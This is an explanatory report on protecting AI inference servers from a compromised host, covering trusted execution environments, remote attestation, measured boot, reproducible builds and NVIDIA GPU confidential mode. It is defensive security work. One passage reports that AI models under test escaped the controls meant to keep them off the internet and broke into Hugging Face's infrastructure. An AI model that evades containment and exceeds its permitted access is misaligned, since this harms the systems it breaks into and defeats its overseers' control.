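# Attestation and trusted hardware for AI servers whose host may be compromised

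## What can an intruder do who controls an AI server?

Large language models run on servers in data centres. Firmware, the software built into a server's components, starts the hardware. A hypervisor then divides the server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Here, "host" means the server together with its hypervisor, firmware and administrators. Reshetova and Bilbao note in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host traditionally has unlimited access to the data of the virtual machines it runs. Confidential computing tries to remove that access by using features of the processor to keep a program and its data out of the host's reach. It also gives outsiders a way to check which program is running.

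### Who wants to hide what

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes three parties that are usually involved with an AI server. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants to hide its architecture and its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, from the other two. The user wants to hide prompts and answers from the other two. The service provider runs the machines and wants to be able to assure the model owner and the user that it cannot see what they want to hide.

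Hiding the prompt from the provider is harder than hiding the weights from the user. *SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for private inference, treats the weights as already safe from the user, who receives only the model's output, though it leaves aside the theft of a model through masses of queries. A developer that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and provider, so the user has only one party to worry about.

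### One request through an ordinary server

Suppose a clinic asks a hosted model to summarise a patient's letter. The clinic's computer (the client) encrypts the letter with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, before sending it, so someone tapping the line sees only ciphertext.

The letter arrives at a gateway, which accepts connections, checks the customer's account and passes requests on. TLS commonly ends here, so the gateway decrypts the letter before forwarding it. An intruder who controls the gateway can read the letter, see which account sent it, and alter the text before the model receives it.

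The serving software on the CPU then splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that the model works with, and groups requests from many customers so that the GPU can process them together. The same software loaded the weights from disk at start-up. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists what lies unencrypted in host memory and on the links between chips during these steps: the prompt, the generated tokens, the weights, and the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far. An intruder at this point can read the requests of every customer in the batch. They can also copy the weights and run the model elsewhere with no filters.

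An input filter then checks the prompt for problems such as requests for help with building a weapon. Filters, access checks and logging form the enforcement code, the software that applies rules to a model's use. Because it is ordinary software, the intruder can study it to learn what it lets through, loosen its threshold, or replace it with a program that approves everything. The clinic would not notice, because harmless requests would get the same answers as before.

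The GPU does the main computation, and an ordinary GPU offers no protection from an intruder. *SpliTEE* assumes that the provider can see everything sent to the GPU and every computation on it. An intruder can also swap the model for a cheaper or doctored one. This undermines what Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call computational integrity, the assurance that an output came from the program the operator claims to run. They add that it is not uncommon for others to suspect an organisation of running a different program from the one it claims to run.

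An output filter checks the answer before it is returned. The intruder can disable the filter or rewrite the answer after the check. Finally, the server writes a log entry, which abuse teams and incident responders rely on. The intruder can read old entries, which may contain prompts, and delete or forge new ones. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring protected virtual machines, describes an attacker who does most of this at once with a rootkit, malicious software that embeds itself in the operating system. The rootkit steals the weights, tampers with results and intercepts the calls that other programs would use to detect it.

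### Why encryption and software defences fall short

Operators already encrypt disks and network connections, but these measures don't protect data while a server is processing it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, distinguishes data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (during processing). Disk encryption protects data if someone steals the disk. On a running server, however, the operating system holds the disk key and decrypts files for any program with sufficient rights, including the intruder's. Similarly, TLS protects data only until a machine decrypts it.

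Some machine must decrypt the prompt, because inference multiplies the numbers in the prompt by the numbers in the weights, and the processor needs the actual values. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data, would avoid this. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier work that it can make a computation up to 10,000 times slower, and that even small networks for recognising handwritten digits took minutes. Homomorphic encryption also does not guarantee that the server performed the right computation.

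Software defences on the same host fail for a different reason, which the Consortium states as a rule: "Security is only as strong as the layers below it." A malware scanner or a program that checks whether the filter is intact reads files and memory through the operating system, so an intruder in the operating system controls what it receives. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a kernel module, an add-on to the core of the operating system, that isolates one process from the rest but can be switched off by another kernel module. Moving the defence down into the hypervisor helps only until the intruder controls the hypervisor too.

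### Break-ins on AI infrastructure

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw that could give an outsider such control. Many AI clouds separate their customers with containers, which package a program with its files but share the host's operating system kernel. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. A helper program with full privileges on the host accepted settings from the container it was preparing, and a malicious container could use these settings to make the helper run the attacker's code. The attacker then had root access (unrestricted rights) on the host and could reach the data and models of every other customer on that machine. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

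Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15. Researchers had demonstrated the attack, but it was not known to have been used in a theft. Three days after the bulletin, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none" in a note attached to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before, and it advised against relying on containers alone and recommended adding a stronger barrier such as virtual machines.

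The isolation between a virtual machine and its host can also fail. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a kernel flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory on live systems at the hosting company Vercel. Using the flaw to run code on the host worked only in the laboratory.

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software to run code on a worker machine. The intruder then took control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets, but the company found no tampering with its public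 models.

The intruder was an AI system. OpenAI later stated that its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking skills, after getting around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's description of a "platform-level compromise". Hugging Face's account does not mention stolen weights, but it documents the step from an upload that anyone could make to control of a server.

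### Four attackers

The Hugging Face intruder is an example of a remote intruder with administrator rights. Such an attacker breaks in over the network or escapes from another customer's container on the same host. The attacker can then do anything that software on the host can do, but has no physical access to the hardware.

A cloud operator already has such an intruder's powers as part of the job. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists rogue administrators who read prompts or weights from raw memory among the main threats to hosted models. Operators also run the control plane, the interfaces a provider uses to shut down, copy and reconfigure machines and to change their security policies. An outsider with a stolen operator password has the same powers.

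A technician with physical access can open the case and carry out attacks that software cannot, such as fitting an interposer, a small circuit between the processor and its memory that observes or disturbs their traffic. Vendors differ on whether their products are meant to withstand such attacks. The Consortium says confidential computing should address basic physical attacks, including the monitoring of memory buses, but excludes long, invasive work with tools like electron microscopes. AMD excludes more physical attacks. When researchers reported one that needs physical access to the motherboard, AMD announced no fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, saying that the attack lies outside the product's published threat model, the list of attacks the product is designed to resist.

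The last attacker is a supplier who tampers with parts before they reach the data centre, by planting code in a vendor's software or swapping hardware in transit. The Consortium expects protection against crude changes, such as an added debugging port. It excludes attacks made while the processor is being manufactured or when the factory installs its keys.

Designers can treat the host as hostile without believing that the provider is dishonest. Reshetova and Bilbao say the reason to stop trusting the host is that it contains a lot of software, any part of which may have a flaw.

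### Trusted execution environments

The hardware defense is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area designed so that the host cannot read or change its memory or code. The Consortium's definition requires that outsiders be unable to view or alter the data in use inside the TEE, or to alter the code. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor usually encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold the keys, so an intruder who copies the memory gets ciphertext. The hardware also disables the debugging functions that would let one program watch another, and it can sign a statement of which code it loaded.

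A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An operator can move an existing AI system, including its operating system, into a CVM with few changes.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It includes nearly everything on an ordinary server, and a TEE makes it much smaller. Its foundation is the root of trust, the component that all other trust depends on, which is usually a key and circuitry in the chip. An attacker who obtains that key can make a fake TEE pass for a real one.

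The host still allots processor time, memory and network bandwidth, so it can starve or stop a TEE at any time, and TEE designers do not try to prevent this. The host also supplies much of a CVM's outside input. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that it could feed the CVM a false time or predictable "random" numbers.

A TEE protects only what happens inside it. If TLS still ends at a gateway outside, the intruder reads the clinic's letter there, and the GPU is a separate device that needs its own protection. A TEE also doesn't repair faulty software within it. The attacker in *RealmEye* gets into a CVM through an ordinary network flaw or a tampered component. The isolation then helps the attacker, because a hypervisor that might otherwise have scanned the machine for rootkits can't look inside. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, judges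 the technology insufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

TEEs differ most in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX, the oldest compared here, protects a single process, often together with a small "library" operating system that handles the process's interactions with the host. TDX and SEV-SNP enclose a full operating system. Amazon's AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that a customer starts alongside a normal rented one.

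| Type | What it encloses | Who and what the user must still trust | What drops out of the trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave (Intel SGX) | One program, often with a library operating system | Intel's processor and firmware; the code in the enclave | Host operating system, hypervisor, administrators |
| CVM (Intel TDX) | A whole virtual machine | Intel's processor and firmware; the full operating system and services in the CVM | Host operating system, hypervisor, administrators |
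| CVM (AMD SEV-SNP) | A whole virtual machine | AMD's processor and firmware; the full operating system and services in the CVM | Hypervisor, BIOS (start-up firmware), cloud management software, other virtual machines, attached devices |
| AWS Nitro Enclave | A stripped-down virtual machine | Amazon, for the hardware, the hypervisor and the signing key; the code in the enclave | The customer's own rented machine and its administrators |

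The SEV-SNP row follows a list published by AMD. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models in both Intel products and found TDX considerably easier to use for complex workloads, because standard AI software runs on it without changes. But with TDX, an attacker can try to exploit every service in the virtual machine's operating system.

Nitro is different because Amazon both runs the cloud and builds the protection against its own access. Amazon says the design gives its operators no access, and has put that in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that outsiders can hardly verify this promise, although Amazon had the security firm NCC Group examine the design. Nitro may be enough for a user who mainly fears a remote intruder on the rented machine. A user who wants protection from the cloud company itself gets more from a CVM, where the root of trust belongs to a chip maker.

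## How does a machine prove which code it is running?

A clinic that sends a patient's letter to a hosted model cannot inspect the server, but remote attestation gives it a statement signed by the server's processor. When code is loaded into a TEE, the hardware computes and records a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes. This hash is called a measurement. The hardware puts the measurement in an attestation report and signs the report with a key that the host is not meant to reach. The clinic's software then compares the measurement with the reference value, the measurement that approved code should produce.

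### The parties involved

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties in this exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in 2023. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, in this case the CVM and its processor. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values. The relying party acts on the outcome, as the clinic's client does when it decides whether to send the letter. The verifier depends on an endorser, usually the chip maker, to vouch for the hardware's ability to measure and sign, and on a provider of reference values.

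The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the "passport model", the CVM sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to each client. In the "background-check model", the client receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The passport model saves work because many clients can use the same result, but the result may be out of date by the time a client sees it. A client can also verify the evidence itself without an outside service, but it then has to parse each chip maker's report format.

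### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. In measured boot, each stage also hashes, or "measures", the next one before running it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a device's read-only start-up code measures the bootloader, which measures the operating system kernel. The measurement has to come first because malicious code, once running, could falsify a measurement of itself. The earlier stage must also store the result where later code cannot alter it.

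Hardware provides this storage as a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Each new measurement updates the register by the same rule:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The rule comes from the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many ordinary computers. Intel copied it for TDX, which gives each CVM four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. They start at zero and use SHA-384, a standard hash function with a 384-bit output.

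A toy hash shows how the rule works. It starts at 0. For each input number, it multiplies the running value by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1009. Suppose a machine loads firmware made of the bytes 5, 8, 2, then a kernel (7, 1, 9), then a safety filter (4, 4, 6). An intruder changes the kernel's middle byte from 1 to 2.

| Component loaded | Measurement, approved code | Register, approved code | Measurement, altered kernel | Register, altered kernel |
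|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | | 0 |
| Firmware | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Kernel | 713 | 14 | 744 | 45 |
| Safety filter | 947 | 372 | 947 | 324 |

With the approved kernel, the second update is 31 × 10 + 713 = 1023, which leaves a remainder of 14. With the altered kernel, it is 31 × 10 + 744 = 1054, which leaves 45. The filter is identical in both cases, but the final values are 372 and 324 because each update depends on all earlier ones. The order of loading also affects the result, so loading the approved filter before the approved kernel would give 329.

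The altered kernel controls the machine, so it could load a doctored filter and still submit the expected measurement, 947. That would not help the intruder, because the firmware recorded the kernel's own measurement before the kernel ran. The intruder would have to find a later input that brings the register back to 372. This is easy with the toy hash, since any component with a measurement of 995 would work. SHA-384 has 2^384 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output.

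In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) changed one line of a safety filter's code in a test on AWS Nitro Enclaves. The measurement failed to match in all 10 trials.

### The launch measurement of a CVM

On a physical computer, the chain of measurements can start from code in read-only memory. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) has no such memory of its own, and the host supplies the first code it runs, so the hardware measures that code as the host loads it.

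In TDX, the TDX module does this work. It is Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the processor and manages the CVMs. The host hands over memory one page at a time. As Intel describes it, the module feeds each page's address into a running SHA-384 hash, followed by the page's contents in 256-byte chunks. Including the addresses stops the host from rearranging approved pages into a different program. Once the host closes the measurement, the module can add no more pages in this way. The final hash value is called MRTD. The loader may leave a page's contents out of the hash if the CVM's own code will wipe the page before use, so an auditor has to check that the code does wipe it.

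MRTD often covers only the virtual firmware that starts the CVM. The firmware then uses the run-time registers to record the kernel and whatever else it loads. Programs can add measurements later. According to Linux kernel documentation (2025), Linux has offered a simple interface for reading and extending the four registers since version 6.16. An operator could use this interface to record the settings of a safety filter.

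AMD's attestation report holds the launch measurement in a field called MEASUREMENT and has no equivalent of the run-time registers. One solution is to include the later components in the launch measurement. Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields*, which documents a commercial CVM service, lists what the service's measurement covers: the firmware, the kernel and its start-up options, two file systems, and the file that specifies which containers to run.

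### The signed report

The launch measurement is one of many fields. Intel's specification and AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) use different names for fields with similar functions.

| Content | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data present at launch | MRTD | MEASUREMENT |
| Software loaded later | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None |
| Data that the guest adds | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA |
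| Security settings, including debug mode | ATTRIBUTES | POLICY |
| Version of the processor's firmware | CPUSVN and TEE_TCB_SVN | REPORTED_TCB |
| Labels or data supplied at launch | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG | HOST_DATA |
| Key that signs the report | The quoting enclave's key | VCEK or VLEK |

Signing takes two steps in TDX. First, the guest (the software inside the CVM) requests a report from the TDX module. The processor protects this report with a secret key that it never releases, so only the same machine can check the report. Then a small SGX program called the quoting enclave has the processor check the report, and signs the contents with a key that outsiders can verify. Intel calls the signed version a quote. On some newer platforms, a special CVM replaces the quoting enclave, and a hardware security engine certifies that CVM's key.

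AMD builds a separate security processor into the chip, and that processor's firmware creates and signs the report. The guest's request passes through the hypervisor, which could try to tamper with it. The guest and the firmware therefore encrypt their messages with keys that only they hold, and number them so that the firmware can detect a dropped or repeated message. The usual signing key is the VCEK, which the firmware derives from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware version. The alternative is the VLEK, which AMD issues to a cloud provider to load into its machines.

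A signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose key made it. The manufacturer establishes this with a chain of certificates, each a signed statement about the next key. The verifier needs to store only the manufacturer's root key in advance. For TDX, the chain runs from Intel's root key to a key held by a second SGX program on the server, the provisioning certification enclave. That key signs the certificate for the quoting enclave's key, which signs the report. AMD's chain runs from its root key, through an intermediate key, to the individual chip's VCEK.

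### The nonce and the guest's key

A genuine report could still be an old recording or come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. Verifiers guard against both with the field for the guest's own data, which holds 64 bytes in either design.

To rule out an old report, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The guest puts the nonce in its data field, and the verifier checks that the report signed by the processor contains the same number. A match shows that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the number. A timestamp would be simpler, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs can get the time only from an outside clock, which they cannot trust. They also note that a fresh signature may cover old values. The launch measurement, for example, may be weeks old when the hardware signs it.

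To tie the report to a connection, the guest creates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key there. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and puts the result in the report's data field. The verifier recomputes the hash using the public key it received. If the result matches the data field, the client can encrypt the letter so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

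The processor signs this field without interpreting it, so the hash has meaning only because the measurement identifies the code that put it there. An auditor can then check that this code generates its own key and never exports it. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) warn in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that even a valid report does not show that the key came from good random numbers or that nobody else has a copy.

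### What the verifier checks

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks: a valid signature chain, a matching measurement and a fresh nonce. A verifier that made only these checks could still accept a machine with outdated firmware or a connection to an impostor. A fuller list has six checks, starting with the signature because the verifier can't rely on the other fields until it has confirmed it.

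1. The verifier checks the report's signature and every certificate up to the manufacturer's root, and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them. Without this check, anyone could write a report in a text editor and fill in the expected measurements. Partial checks are dangerous too. If an operator turns on a setting called MaskChipKey, AMD's firmware fills the signature field with zeros, and a verifier must reject the result. A report forged with a stolen signing key would still pass.

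2. The verifier compares the firmware versions with the oldest ones it considers safe. Otherwise it would accept a genuine processor with a known hole, through which the host might read the CVM's memory. On AMD machines the hypervisor sets the reported version, but the firmware does not let it claim a newer version than the one installed. The host may also be able to return to older firmware later. Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes a host command that commits the installed version and so prevents this. A careful verifier therefore also reads the report's COMMITTED_TCB field.

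3. The verifier confirms that debug mode is off. Intel gives the host commands to read and write the private memory of a CVM that runs in debug mode, and AMD's firmware has similar ones. The setting is in a different field from the launch measurement, so approved code in debug mode produces exactly the expected measurement. A verifier that ignored the setting would send the letter to a machine whose memory the host can read.

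4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. If it skipped this step, any program in a genuine TEE would pass, including one that an intruder wrote to copy prompts. On TDX it must compare the run-time registers as well as MRTD. A verifier that checked only MRTD might confirm the virtual firmware and accept any kernel loaded after it.

5. The verifier checks that the report contains its nonce. Without one, the host could replay a report from a time when the machine ran approved code on safe firmware. The bound key limits the damage, because a replayed report is of little use without the matching private key. But an intruder who once stole such a key could use it with the old report indefinitely.

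6. The verifier checks that the report contains the hash of the key used for the connection. If it did not, an intruder could pass along a genuine report from a genuine CVM, offer the client a different key, and read everything the client sent. AMD also lets the host request a report about a running CVM. The data field in such a report is all zeros, so it fails this check. Even with a bound key, some protocols remain open to relay attacks, in which a client accepts a report from a different machine.

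These checks take little time. On Nitro Enclaves, Jin and colleagues measured about 98 milliseconds to produce an attestation and 5 to verify it. When they changed a random byte of the signed document, verification failed in all 100 trials.

### Where reference values come from

The fourth check is only as good as the reference value. If the operator publishes only a number, a match shows that the server runs the code the operator chose, but the clinic still has to trust the operator about what that code does. Removing this dependence requires that outsiders can trace the number back to source code they can read.

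Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone who could be harmed by a leak be able to audit the source code. The model owner and the service provider can share it privately or publish it so that users can inspect it too. Publishing the code need not expose the model, because the program in the TEE is a general loader that receives the encrypted weights only after it starts. Auditors look for any way prompts or weights could leave the TEE.

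A server can pass attestation while running code that differs from the audited source. A build system compiles the source into a binary, the machine code that the processor executes, and packages it as an image. The measurement covers the image, not the source. The model owner could publish clean source code, add a line that saves prompts, build the image from the altered code, and publish that image's hash as the reference value. The processor would measure the image correctly and all six checks would pass, but the clinic would have no protection from the model owner. If the service provider builds the image instead, the model owner faces the same problem, because the provider could add code that sends out the weights.

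Even an honest builder can publish the hash of a bad image, because an intruder who gets into the build system can insert the same line without the builder's knowledge. The attestation is still valid, since the hardware hashed the bytes it received and the signature doesn't show what those bytes do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for this reason. They cite a 2016 security talk about a build process for SGX programs that downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced those tools with malicious ones.

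Reproducible builds address both problems. A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce the same image, bit for bit. One party publishes the image, and the others build it themselves and compare hashes. If the hashes match, they can discard their own copies. Making a build reproducible takes some engineering, because ordinary builds often include the date, the order in which the disk lists files, or the name of a folder on the builder's machine. Every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to assembling the container and packaging the final image. The builders should also get their tools from different places where they can, because if they all use the same infected compiler, they will produce the same bad image and the hashes will match.

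If a build is not reproducible, analysts can compare the binary with the source using tools such as BinDiff, which finds differences between two compiled programs. This gives weaker assurance because two untampered builds may differ in many harmless ways, and an analyst has to recognise any harmful difference among them. The parties can also adopt an image from an independent project, but somebody still has to check that project's build by one of these methods.

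A public transparency log makes it harder to give a bad image to a single victim. The operator adds the hash of every released image to the log, where entries can't be changed or deleted. The verifier accepts a measurement only with proof that it is in the log. Web browsers use similar logs to detect wrongly issued website certificates.

Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. The log's operator signs this final value, called the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier uses these hashes to recompute the root. For a log with a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the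 log and show the victim a false one, so independent observers need to compare the roots they receive.

A log gives researchers a permanent record to examine, but it does not stop anyone from publishing a bad image. The record helps only if somebody examines it and can obtain the source and the image behind each hash.

One server may need reference values from the chip maker for its firmware, the cloud provider for the virtual firmware, and the model owner for the serving software. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a proposed common format for these values, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest. Each update brings new values, and the verifier has to drop the old ones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attacks in which an intruder starts a retired image with a known flaw. The image's hash is genuine and may still be in the log, so the verifier also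 needs a current list of approved versions.

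## How is the protection extended to the GPU, and what does it cost?

A CVM keeps the clinic's letter in memory that the host cannot read, but the model runs on a GPU, which has its own memory. The CVM has to send the GPU the model's weights at start-up and the letter's tokens with each request. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that code and data must end up unencrypted in the GPU's memory. On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrators can read and change that memory over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. Earlier researchers also reconstructed neural networks from tapped PCIe traffic. An intruder who cannot get into the CVM could therefore still take the weights from the GPU.

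### Two designs

One solution is an accelerator (a GPU or another chip built for AI computation) with its own TEE. The chip proves its identity, agrees on encryption keys with the CVM, and blocks host access to its own memory.

The other design attaches an ordinary accelerator to a CVM. The accelerator has no protected area, so security depends on the CVM and on the link between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this design as a fallback for chips without a TEE. The blogger elsiejang1 relays their warning in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the design is not fully secure and may be open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing.

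NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with its own TEE. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, a list of the company's posts, dates early access to July 2023 and general release to April 2024.

### How NVIDIA's confidential mode starts

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the mode works. Gu and colleagues worked out much of the rest from patents, the open parts of the driver, and recorded exchanges between the software and an H100.

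The GPU enters confidential mode when it resets. It starts several small built-in processors in sequence and checks NVIDIA's signature on their firmware, so the host can't install altered firmware. One of them, the GPU System Processor (GSP), runs the GPU's control software. Another, SEC2, checks and decrypts data and commands from the CVM.

Next, the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM opens a session with the GSP using SPDM, an industry standard for identifying hardware components and agreeing on keys. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive all their other keys from it. An H100 has 44 of these derived keys: six for the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of GPU memory.

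The GPU also uses a firewall to restrict the host's access. To test it, Gu and colleagues read the whole range of addresses where an H100 exposes its control registers, which took about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 locations still returned values, and no public document explains what each register does.

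The CVM can now send data. No device may read a CVM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the tokens and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which is memory the CVM shares with the host. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region of GPU memory. Results return the same way. Each channel uses a counter in its encryption, so the GPU rejects any old message that the host replays.

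### The GPU's own report

The GPU has its own root of trust, a device key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. Each time it starts, the GPU derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. It then uses the device key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

Software in the CVM usually acts as the first verifier. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this software sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report containing it. The report has 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether the company has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

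The verifier then downloads NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests (signed lists of reference values) for those versions and compares every measurement with them. If all the measurements match, the CVM can switch the GPU to its ready state.

Customers can also have NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service do the comparison. It checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

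With either method, NVIDIA supplies the firmware and the values the verifier expects. A match shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released. Outsiders can't rebuild that firmware from source the way they can rebuild a reproducible CVM image, so they have to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does.

### Why the two reports must be tied together

A valid CPU report shows that approved code is running in a CVM, and a valid GPU report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode. Checking the two reports separately does not show that this CVM is using this GPU. An intruder could attach an ordinary GPU to the CVM and forward a report from a confidential GPU in another machine. The clinic's letter would then be in memory that the host can read. An intruder could also connect a confidential GPU to an ordinary virtual machine. The driver in that machine holds the session keys, so the host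 could take them and decrypt everything sent between the machine and the GPU.

To link the GPU's report to the CPU's, the code inside the CVM must check the GPU's report, confirm that it comes from the GPU at the other end of the encrypted session, and refuse to continue if either check fails. If the CPU's report covers this code, a client that verifies the CPU's report can rely on the GPU check too. If a client wants to see the GPU's evidence for itself, the CVM can include a hash of the GPU's report in the data field of the CPU's report, along with the nonce and the CVM's public key. All of this depends on the CPU's signature, so an attacker with a stolen CPU key could defeat the GPU check as well.

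ENCLAVEX, built by Schambach and colleagues, adds a check on the AI program. A module in the CVM's kernel obtains the GPU's report and sends it with the CVM's report to an attestation service, which runs in its own TEE. If both reports are valid, the service gives the module a signing key. The module then measures the AI program and signs the result. The service releases secrets such as decryption keys only after checking this signed measurement. The extra check is needed because operators often manage containers with Kubernetes, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running CVM. ENCLAVEX therefore gives secrets only to the approved program and turns off the kernel functions that could copy its memory.

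Attestation adds little delay if the system reuses results. *OpenPcc* (2026), a prototype that checks both an Intel TDX machine and an H100, reduces the delay to a few milliseconds per request by caching attestation results. NVIDIA says attestation is typically done once, at start-up. However, a reused result may be out of date, as may any result in the passport model.

### What is encrypted and what is only access-controlled

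The confidential mode encrypts data on its way to the GPU but not in the GPU's memory. Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge* that a firewall keeps the host out of that memory. Asad and Grunseid describe GPU memory as encrypted, but they measured speed and did not examine security.

The difference matters if an attacker can probe the memory chips directly, because the data in them is readable. NVIDIA's threat model excludes this attack. The memory is inside the same package as the GPU, and opening the package is likely to destroy the chip. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights is stricter. According to elsiejang1, its second-highest of five security levels requires a TEE that resists physical attacks, and the report noted that GPUs did not yet offer one.

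| Data | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| CVM memory | Encryption by the CPU | Ciphertext |
| Bulk transfers over PCIe | Encryption and a check for changes | Ciphertext and timing |
| Commands to the GSP | Encryption of the contents | Headers and queue positions |
| GPU memory | Access control | Readable data, if someone can probe the chips |
| GPU control registers | Access control | 1,042 readable locations on an H100 |
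| Links between Hopper GPUs | No encryption | Readable data, if someone can tap the links |
| Links between Blackwell GPUs | Encryption | Routing, which the host controls |

For a paper that first appeared as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu and colleagues added their own logging to the driver to look for leaks. They found six paths between the CVM and an H100, and the leaks they confirmed were mostly in metadata and control signals.

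The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GSP, but not the headers or the pointers that mark the next command in the queue. The host could follow the driver's activity and might be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers. On another path, large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so an observer could estimate their size. The driver signed its commands to erase GPU memory but did not encrypt them, and the completion signal had no protection, so the host could watch for erasures or tamper with that signal. A path for memory shared between the CPU and GPU also left some queue data open to changes, although SEC2's signature checks may stop the GPU from running altered commands. The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA.

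The sixth path belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. It is the most important path for an AI service because it carries the prompts and weights. The CUDA runtime and part of its driver are closed, so Gu and colleagues rated the path's security as unknown. Asad and Grunseid later measured a transfer on a B200, a newer GPU. While 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the CVM, they counted 17,505 decryption calls that processed 8.44 GiB in total. This indicates that the bulk data crossed PCIe encrypted, but it doesn't show whether CUDA protects smaller items, such as the settings for each GPU job.

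Outside researchers cannot study much of the rest, including most of the firmware. They cannot tell for certain which built-in processor produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents name different ones.

### From Hopper to Blackwell and Rubin

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, does not encrypt this traffic. Its multi-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, instead assigns a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer. This keeps other customers out, but someone who taps the links can still read the data. Assigning the whole group also wastes capacity when a customer needs only some of the GPUs.

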